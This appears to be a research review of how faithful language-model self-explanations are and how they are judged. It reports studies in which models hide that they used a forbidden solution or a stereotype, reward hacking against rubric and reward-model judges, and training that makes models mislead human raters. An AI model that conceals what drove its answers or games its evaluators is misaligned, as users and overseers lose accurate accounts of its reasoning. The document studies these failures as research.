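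F1 scores were lower on explanations by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash than on those by two small open models. Shen and colleagues conclude that stronger models write more deceptive explanations. But part of the drop may come from how F1 is calculated, because it falls when unfaithful explanations are rarer. A judge that catches 80% of unfaithful explanations and wrongly flags 20% of faithful ones has an F1 of 0.76 if 40% of the explanations are unfaithful, but only 0.55 if 15% are. Random guessing also generally scored lower on the stronger models' explanations.

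Angdembay and colleagues reanalyzed the released data. They first had to work out what the labels meant, because the documentation at the time swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. About 69% of the unfaithful explanations accompanied wrong answers, so labeling every explanation of a wrong answer unfaithful gives an AUROC of about 0.70, though this requires the answer key.

GPT-4o-mini, judging without the answer key, reached 0.782, so it detected more than wrong answers. It did better when the explained model's answer was right (0.830) than when it was wrong (0.679). The explanation of a wrong answer tends to look bad whether it faithfully reports a mistake or hides what actually produced the answer, and the judge had trouble telling these apart.

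A judge's stated reasons are also a self-explanation, so asking for them doesn't solve the problem. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare pairs of summaries and changed only the labels that identified who wrote each one. The judges' choices and stated reasons both shifted towards the labels. Making judges write down their evidence before choosing, without letting them edit it afterwards, reduced the effect.

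People don't seem to judge faithfulness any better than judge models do. In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis by Aziz (2026), eight people rated explanations of why a social media post was or wasn't classified as hate speech. Their faithfulness ratings were almost uncorrelated with the thesis's measure of faithfulness (r below 0.03). They also trusted explanations of wrong classifications almost as much as explanations of correct ones.

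The thesis's measure has a serious weakness, though. It compares an explanation with the words that human annotators marked as their reason for calling a post hateful, but the classifier may have used other reasons. The result therefore shows only that raters didn't notice whether an explanation matched the marked words, not that they can't recognize faithfulness.

### Is it unfaithful to leave out a hint?

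The cue test counts an explanation as unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava object that every explanation leaves things out, because it compresses an enormous computation into a few sentences. An explanation without the hint may be incomplete, they argue, and still describe reasoning that really took place. (By "incomplete" they mean missing an influence on the model, not missing a ground that the conclusion needs.)

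They support this with two experiments on explanations that don't mention the hint. In one, they measured how much of the hint's effect passes through the written explanation. Let p(input, explanation) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading both. Then

direct effect = p(hinted input, original explanation) − p(original input, original explanation)

indirect effect = p(original input, hinted explanation) − p(original input, original explanation)

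where the hinted explanation is the one the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the probability is 10% to begin with. It rises to 30% if the model sees the hint but keeps its original explanation, and to 45% if it sees the original question with the hinted explanation. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points and the indirect effect 35. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The explanations therefore did help to produce the answers, and weren't just decoration added after the model had settled on one.

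In the other experiment, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one out of a given number of explanations would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance with 16 explanations was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. They infer that the hint often shapes the reasoning even when a particular explanation doesn't mention it.

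This experiment is less convincing. If a model mentioned the hint in a random 10% of its explanations, at least one of 16 would mention it 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16), but someone who reads one explanation would still miss it nine times out of ten. The judge's mistakes could also inflate the figure. In the comparison with human labels, it wrongly reported an acknowledgment in about 11% of the explanations that had none. If such errors were independent, the judge would report at least one false acknowledgment in 84% of sets of 16 explanations that had none. The errors can't be that common for every kind of hint, because the judge hardly ever reported an acknowledgment of two less conspicuous kinds in the small models' explanations, however many were sampled.

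*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), by contrast, treats some omissions as deliberate. After answering, the model gets a follow-up question about whether it noticed any hints and whether they influenced it. If it says yes, the paper concludes that the model had noticed the hint and chosen not to report it. But the hint is still in the conversation at that point, so the model may notice it only when asked. A fairer test would put the same question to models whose answers the hint hadn't changed, and check whether they say yes just as often.

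Part of the dispute is about whether an explanation should give steps that helped produce the answer or tell the reader what made the difference. The indirect effects are good evidence that the written steps often do help produce the answer. But suppose the first lender's model checks applications from certain postcodes more closely for weaknesses, finds the high debt ratio and refuses the loan because of it. The debt ratio contributed to the refusal, but the model would have approved an applicant with the same debts from another postcode, and the letter doesn't mention this. If faithfulness means reporting what influenced the answer, the letter fails because it omits the postcode, the influence that matters most to the applicant.

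### Evidence from outside the text

Researchers can get evidence from the explained model itself in several ways.

| Evidence | How to get it | What it can show | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed inputs | Run the model again with one fact changed | Whether that fact affects the answer | Someone has to think of the fact, and testing many is expensive |
| Removed steps | Delete part of the explanation and let the model answer again | Whether the answer depends on those words | The model may work out the missing step again |
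| Unlearned steps | Retrain the model to forget one step | Whether the answer depends on what the model has stored about that step | Needs the model's weights and a lot of computing |
| Internal activations | Train a detector on runs whose cause is known | Whether the influence leaves a readable trace inside the model | Needs access to the model's internals, and may fail on new tasks |

Changing the input is the most direct method and works on any model that someone can query, but the number of runs grows quickly. For a loan file with 20 facts, testing each fact alone takes 20 extra runs, and testing every pair takes another 190. The total is higher still if each run has to be repeated to rule out chance.

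Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, measured this trade-off on the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. The models' own accounts of which words had mattered were often unstable and only weakly faithful. Established methods that probe a model from outside were much more trustworthy, but needed too much computation for routine use with large models. A hybrid method that used the self-explanation as a first guess about what to test produced explanations of similar quality with as little as a tenth of the computation. This is a sensible use for an explanation that can't be trusted on its own, although a method that started from the loan letter would have no reason to test postcodes first.

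Removing steps from an explanation takes little compute, but the results are easy to misread. One common measure deletes each step in turn and averages how much the probability of the answer changes. A large change is supposed to indicate a faithful explanation. On the FaithCoT-Bench labels, Angdembay and colleagues found the reverse, with an AUROC of 0.349. Among correct answers, the average change was 0.23 for explanations labeled faithful and 0.41 for those labeled unfaithful. This is probably because a model that can solve the problem fills in a missing step, while one that is justifying a given answer depends more on the words it has written. Readers assigned these labels, which would normally make the result doubtful, but the reversal also appeared in explanations that the researchers had labeled by running the model with and without a hint.

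Zaman and Srivastava used a cruder version, replacing the whole explanation with three dots to see whether the answer changed. They ran it only on explanations that had failed the cue test. In many settings the answer changed more than 20% of the time, so the model had been using the text. They also tried unlearning, which counts an explanation as faithful if making the model forget any one of its steps changes the answer. For one small Llama model, at least half of the explanations they could test passed, but this standard is lenient, because all the other steps could be irrelevant. The three-dots test took minutes, while the unlearning runs took several hours to several days, and occasionally more than a week, on models far smaller than today's leading ones.

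A finer method is to have the model continue its explanation many times from each of several points. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses this to find where a hint begins to shift the answer, and whether the answer shifts suddenly or through a slight bias that builds from sentence to sentence.

In Ferreira and colleagues' comparison, the detector that read the model's internal activations gave the most consistent results. It read them at the point where the model gave its answer, so it could work even when the written steps revealed nothing or the model had written none. But it had to be trained on labeled examples, which came from running the model with and without the hint, so it avoids reruns only after training. On new sets of questions, the detectors in the comparison still performed well in mathematics but got worse at common-sense questions.

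Angdembay and colleagues had more mixed results. Their detectors could pick out unfaithful explanations of wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B and of correct answers in Qwen-2.5-7B, but they found no signal that worked for both kinds of answer. Telling a model to answer first and justify later was an easy way to produce unfaithful explanations for training. Detectors trained on those explanations didn't recognize the cases that people had labeled, though detectors trained on answers changed by a hint sometimes did. Usually only the developer of a commercial model can try these methods on it.

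A judge can use this kind of evidence if somebody supplies it. If the judge is shown two runs of the first lender's model that differ only in the postcode, one refusing the loan and one approving it, it only has to notice that the letter doesn't mention postcodes. A word search would probably work as well, and the difficult part was thinking to change the postcode.

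## What happens when explanations are optimized against a judge

A judge that misses a detail such as a postcode does limited damage if its score only goes into a report. The damage can grow when developers use the score to decide what people read, for example by keeping the highest-scoring of several drafts or training a model to write text that scores well. Both methods raise the score. Their effect on a property the judge can't detect depends on how that property varies with the score, and training can change that relationship.

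### Picking the best of 16 drafts

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N responses and the user sees only the one that the judge scores highest. Take a property hidden from the judge, such as faithfulness, and measure both it and the score in standard deviations from the average draft. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, then

hidden property = r × score + noise

The noise averages zero and is independent of the score, so it still averages zero when a draft is chosen by its score. The hidden property therefore moves, on average, r times as far as the score. With 16 drafts, the top score is about 1.77 standard deviations above average.

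| Drafts | Winner's score | Hidden property if r = 0.1 | If r = 0 | If r = −0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | +1.03 | +0.10 | 0 | −0.21 |
| 16 | +1.77 | +0.18 | 0 | −0.35 |
| 100 | +2.51 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |

If a judge's scores have a correlation of −0.2 with faithfulness, the draft it picks from 16 is on average about as faithful as one at the 36th percentile, and at a correlation of 0.1 this rises to about the 57th percentile. Selection can therefore help somewhat even with a poor judge, as it did when a reward model trained on completeness picked from 16 responses to rule-based questions.

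To help choose between drafts, a judge's scores must correlate with faithfulness among drafts for the same question. Scores might also rise with faithfulness across questions just because easy questions get explanations that are both well written and faithful, but that would not help the judge choose between 16 drafts for one hard question.

Selection can do much more harm if a judge consistently scores candid letters lower. Suppose nine in ten of the lender's draft letters disclose that the postcode mattered, and the judge ranks those letters below all the others. The lender then sends a candid letter only when all 16 drafts are candid, which happens 19% of the time (0.9^16).

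### How training removes the evidence

Using a judge to select among drafts leaves the model and its mix of drafts unchanged, but training on the judge's scores changes what the model writes. This can destroy the correlation between score and quality that made the judge useful.

In the earlier example, giveaway phrases in some letters let the best possible judge reach an AUROC of 0.68. Suppose the lender now trains its model on that judge's scores. The model learns to put the phrase typical of faithful letters in every letter and leave out the one typical of unfaithful letters, without changing how it decides on loans. Faithful and unfaithful letters now read the same, and the judge's AUROC falls to 0.5. The judge hasn't changed, so a test on the old letters would still give 0.68.

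Researchers look for this loss by grading the same responses with a second, stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* compares the two every 20 training steps. If the training judge is merely more generous by a fixed amount, the difference between the two scores stays constant. <br>

A growing difference between the training judge's scores and the stronger judge's scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge's mistakes, which is how *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines reward hacking. The stronger judge may share some of those mistakes, so a constant difference doesn't rule out reward hacking. Gao and colleagues reported an early result of this kind in 2023. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), they found that training on a reward model's scores beyond a certain point lowered the scores from a second reward model that stood in for true quality.

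In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a judge's verdicts become less reliable when a model is trained on them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. A judge checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question, and the reward was the share of criteria it accepted as met. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the newly accepted criteria were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models.

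With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria, so a developer would have had little warning.

GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising while the panel's leveled off, which random mistakes by the judge wouldn't cause. Random mistakes at a constant rate could still increase the rejected share, because they would make up more of the apparent improvements once the model had run out of real ones. The medical model's results on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by physicians, peaked at step 200. By step 450, the model had lost a quarter of its improvement.

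The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points the answer never stated, or accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of what the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, in nearly the same proportions.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without it. This measure closely followed the panel's scores and peaked within 100 training steps of them, whereas GPT-4o-mini's scores gave no reason to stop training.

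### A forbidden solution and a stereotype

Training can also reward a model for hiding what it did. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) introduces two tasks in which a model can reach the answer a reward model favors by using information it was told not to use.

In Math Book, the model gets a multiple-choice algebra problem and a "math book" with three problems and two solutions. One of the solutions is for the problem the model has to solve, and the prompt forbids using it. In BiasQA, the model chooses a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence about someone in a profession, such as a toolmaker. The prompt forbids relying on stereotypes about professions.

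The researchers then applied the cue test. For the run without the cue, they replaced the solution with an unrelated one or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't mention a cue that had produced the correct or stereotyped answer.

Two public reward models, with 27 billion and 8 billion parameters, scored the responses. They read only the prompt and the response. In a check on 200 Math Book problems, when the prompt forbade using the solution, the larger model gave correct answers high scores if the explanation concealed that the solution was used and lower scores if the explanation disclosed it. When the prompt didn't forbid using the solution, correct answers scored well either way. Penalizing a broken instruction is reasonable, but a reward model that reads only text can do so only when the response discloses the violation.

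The table shows what happened when the larger reward model picked the best of 16 responses by Llama-3.1-8B.

| | One response | Best of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Math Book** | | |
| Correct, with the solution available | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Correct, without it | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Admits using the solution, when available | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| **BiasQA** | | |
| Stereotyped answer, with the profession named | 56.7% | 72.4% |
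| Stereotyped answer, without it | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| Admits using a stereotype, with the profession named | 23.3% | 30.3% |

In Math Book, selection raised accuracy by 18 percentage points while admissions became even rarer. But it also raised accuracy by 22 points when the solution wasn't available, so most of the 18-point rise isn't evidence of greater use of the solution. The advantage from having the solution shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0, but selection also left fewer errors for the solution to prevent. Having the solution cut the error rate by 43% before selection and by 70% after it, so whether its effect grew or shrank depends on the measure.

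BiasQA gives clearer evidence. Selection barely changed the answers when the sentence named no profession, but it increased the effect of naming one from 7.6 points to 20.9. Admissions rose by only 7 points.

Ferreira and colleagues also trained the model with direct preference optimization. The model wrote 10 responses to each training question, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Training made responses like the higher-scoring one more likely and responses like the lower-scoring one less likely. To test the trained model, they sampled 16 responses to each question and took the majority answer.

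The share of unfaithful explanations in BiasQA rose from 14.1% to 25.0% with the larger reward model and fell to 9.8% with the smaller one. It fell because the trained model chose the stereotyped pronoun more often even when the sentence named no profession (57% of the time, up from 47%), so naming one made less difference. Admissions also fell, from 2.6% to 0.6%, so they don't explain the drop. In Math Book, the share of unfaithful explanations rose from 27% to about 34% with both reward models.

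A Llama model with 3 billion parameters gave similar results. Its unfaithful explanations in Math Book rose from 21% to 40% with either reward model. In BiasQA they rose from 17% to about 20% with the larger reward model and fell to 12% with the smaller one.

### Telling the reward model what the text leaves out

The remedy that Ferreira and colleagues tested gives the reward model some of the missing information:

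1. The explained model answers the question with the cue available.
2. It answers again without the cue.
3. If the answer changes, a program adds a sentence to the original response admitting that the model used the cue.
4. The reward model scores the response with that sentence included.

One version adds the sentence whenever the answer changes. A narrower version adds it only if the original answer was the correct or stereotyped one and the new answer isn't. The table gives the share of unfaithful explanations after preference training.

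| Task and reward model | Before training | No remedy | Any change flagged | Narrower flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiasQA, larger | 14.1% | 25.0% | 7.5% | 11.7% |
| BiasQA, smaller | 14.1% | 9.8% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Math Book, larger | 27.2% | 33.9% | 35.2% | 32.5% |
| Math Book, smaller | 27.2% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 31.6% |

The remedy worked well in BiasQA and hardly at all in Math Book, possibly because the flags in Math Book were often mistaken. Without the solution, the model gets many of the algebra problems wrong, and its answers may vary by chance from one run to the next whether or not it used the solution.

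The remedy did better with best-of-16 selection. With the larger reward model, the narrower flag removed 41% of the cue's effect in Math Book and 71% in BiasQA. Adding the admission to every response had little effect, so the benefit came from identifying which responses had used the cue, not from the wording.

This remedy mainly penalizes using the cue. The program adds its sentence whether or not the explanation already admits using the cue, so both kinds of explanation end up containing an admission. Hiding the cue no longer earns extra reward, but neither does admitting it. The model can avoid the penalty only by giving an answer that doesn't depend on the cue.

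The admission rates mostly fit this account. After training with the larger reward model, they stayed at about zero in Math Book. In BiasQA they were 7.2% without the remedy and 19.0% or 10.3% with it, so candor may have improved somewhat. But the model that detected admissions matched hand labels on only 79% of a BiasQA sample, and its errors often came from reporting stereotypes that weren't there.

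A lender that forbids the use of postcodes would be satisfied with a model that stopped using them, but a doctor who wants to know what a model relied on needs its explanation to be accurate. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded this accuracy directly in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They inserted a word or a suggested answer into a question and checked whether it changed the model's answer. They rewarded the explanation for mentioning the insertion if the answer had changed, and for leaving it out if the answer hadn't.

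For example, a question might ask why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding "secretly" changes the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the explanation has to mention the secrecy. The insertion changed the answer in exactly half of the training cases, so always mentioning it would earn no more than never mentioning it.

Training raised the correlation between influence and mention from near zero to between 0.40 and 0.66 in two models with 8 billion parameters. If a model mentions the insertion half the time, a correlation of 0.66 means it correctly mentions or omits it in 83% of cases. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but barely to new kinds of insertion. The Llama model trained on single words reached a correlation of only 0.18 when tested on suggested answers, and the Qwen model showed no transfer.

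The explanations also became shorter, so they may leave out context that a reader needs. Cheah and colleagues measured each insertion's influence only before training, so part of the gain may come from the model's answers shifting towards the old labels. Like the remedy for BiasQA, this method works only for influences that somebody has thought to test.

### Evidence from larger models

Models with 3 or 8 billion parameters are small by current standards, and the evidence about larger models is less direct. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, collected pairs of explanations from large reasoning models that had followed a hint. Both explanations in a pair gave the same answer to the same question, but only one mentioned the hint's influence. GPT-4o then scored each explanation from 0 to 10 for how well it followed the user's instructions.

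Excluding ties, GPT-4o scored the explanation that hid the hint higher in 63% of pairs from a Gemini model and 71% of pairs from a Qwen model. Some prompts told the model not to let the hint bias it, which could justify a lower score for admitting to using the hint, but the preference also appeared when the hint was a professor's opinion and the prompt gave no such instruction. Choosing the shorter explanation would also select the one that hid the hint in 69% to 82% of pairs.

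This experiment shows an incentive to hide hints, but it doesn't replicate the training results because Chua and Evans didn't train any models. They used GPT-4o in place of the reward models that companies use. A reward based only on the final answer would be the same for both explanations in a pair. Chua and Evans suggest this may be why DeepSeek-R1, which was trained mainly with such rewards, mentioned the influence of a professor's opinion 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model that doesn't specialize in reasoning.

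Rewarding a model only for its answers removes the incentive to write a pleasing explanation, but it doesn't reward an honest one. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a study in which such training made a model exploit a misleading signal more often without making it more likely to mention the signal. Research on models that learn to evade monitors or manipulate judges raises the same general concern that a text becomes weaker evidence about its writer once the writer's reward depends on that text.

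### More points for worse answers

Some of the damage from training is visible in the text, but the judge misses it because of how the scoring works. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions using scores from a judge that checked each criterion in a rubric and added up the points. The model's score on rubrics of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which training hadn't used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

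The trained model's answers were four times as long as the untrained model's. When told only that the user's baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral to a doctor in a long text. Two judge models that compared answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model's in 66% and 94% of cases.

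Adding up points was a larger part of the problem than length, since easy points can make up for a missing essential one. A version trained to write answers 42% shorter scored only 27.1 on the physicians' criteria. Suppose a rubric for the loan letter gives one point each for the debt ratio, the limit, the missing guarantor and the small deposit, and one each for six extras such as a phone number and opening hours. A letter that omits the deposit but includes every extra gets nine points, while a letter with all four facts and three extras gets seven. If the four facts earned points only when all of them were present, the first letter would get six points and the second would get seven.

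The problem appeared before any training, when the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Grouping the same criteria so that all those in a group had to be met together raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Rewriting the groups and adding conditions that would void each group raised it to 36.8. These changes recovered about a third of the loss or slightly more, but the model did much worse than before training. Points from different groups still added up, so training still rewarded writing more.

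Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal even with their stronger training judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained medical model's answers on 86% of questions. Without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. After training, the model's answers were more complete (+1.07 on a seven-point scale) but less factually correct (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91). They also contained more false claims.

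About 90% of the points in these rubrics depended on including something, and only 9% on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this imbalance caused the decline, but they didn't change the rubrics to test this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the reversal to adding up the points. The two explanations are compatible, and the partial recovery after grouping suggests that neither is a full explanation alone.

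A judge could notice a buried referral if instructed to look for one, but detecting a false claim may require a source that the judge doesn't have. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes several defenses. Some developers train a specialized judge on human labels, and others keep adding rules against tricks that appear during training. Some working on code combine the rubric score with the result of running the program, which is the only one of these defenses that gives the judge information beyond the text.

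### Human raters

Human judges can also reward convincing mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a reward meant to reflect human approval. People had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or a program it had written, was correct. They reported that training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 for the programs.

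Later work casts doubt on these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the study's code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. After fixing them in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but the original study is poor evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

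Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the passage task, nothing rewarded the models for explaining themselves well, and raters often chose "unsure". The bugs may have affected this experiment too, but it is plausible that a correct answer with a poor explanation can leave readers no better able to trust it.

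### When optimization does no harm

Optimizing a score is harmless if the score covers everything the reader needs, or if the properties it leaves out don't get worse as it rises. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on rubrics improved a model's performance on writing tasks. Scores on separate criteria rose by 16 points, and both judges preferred the trained model's work in nearly every comparison. The reason is unclear, but the trained model may have worked its extra material into the text instead of adding it separately.

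An exact check is harder to fool than a judge, but an unhelpful explanation can still pass it. For example, a program can determine whether an explanation of a family's housing denial has recourse validity, meaning that changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision. A model trained only to pass that check could learn to list every fact in the file, because citing more facts can never make an explanation fail. The family would still not know what to change. To prevent this, the reward would also need to penalize irrelevant facts.

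Sometimes the property hidden from the judge doesn't matter. A student who wants to know why the sky is blue needs a correct and clear explanation, which doesn't have to describe how the model produced it. Optimizing that explanation for clarity is fine as long as something else checks that the physics is correct.

Developers can also check the essential properties first and let the judge choose only among the drafts that pass. If four of 16 letters give every reason for a refusal, the judge picks the clearest of those four and can't choose a better-written letter that leaves a reason out. This doesn't protect faithfulness unless one of the checks involves rerunning the model.

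Stopping training early sometimes avoids the damage. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved on HealthBench for 200 steps before it got worse. But in another run from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, so there may be no safe early period.

The best test is to measure the hidden property before and after training, using information the training judge never had. The lender could rerun a few hundred applications with a different postcode and count how often the decision changes and, when it does, how often the letter lists postcode as a factor.
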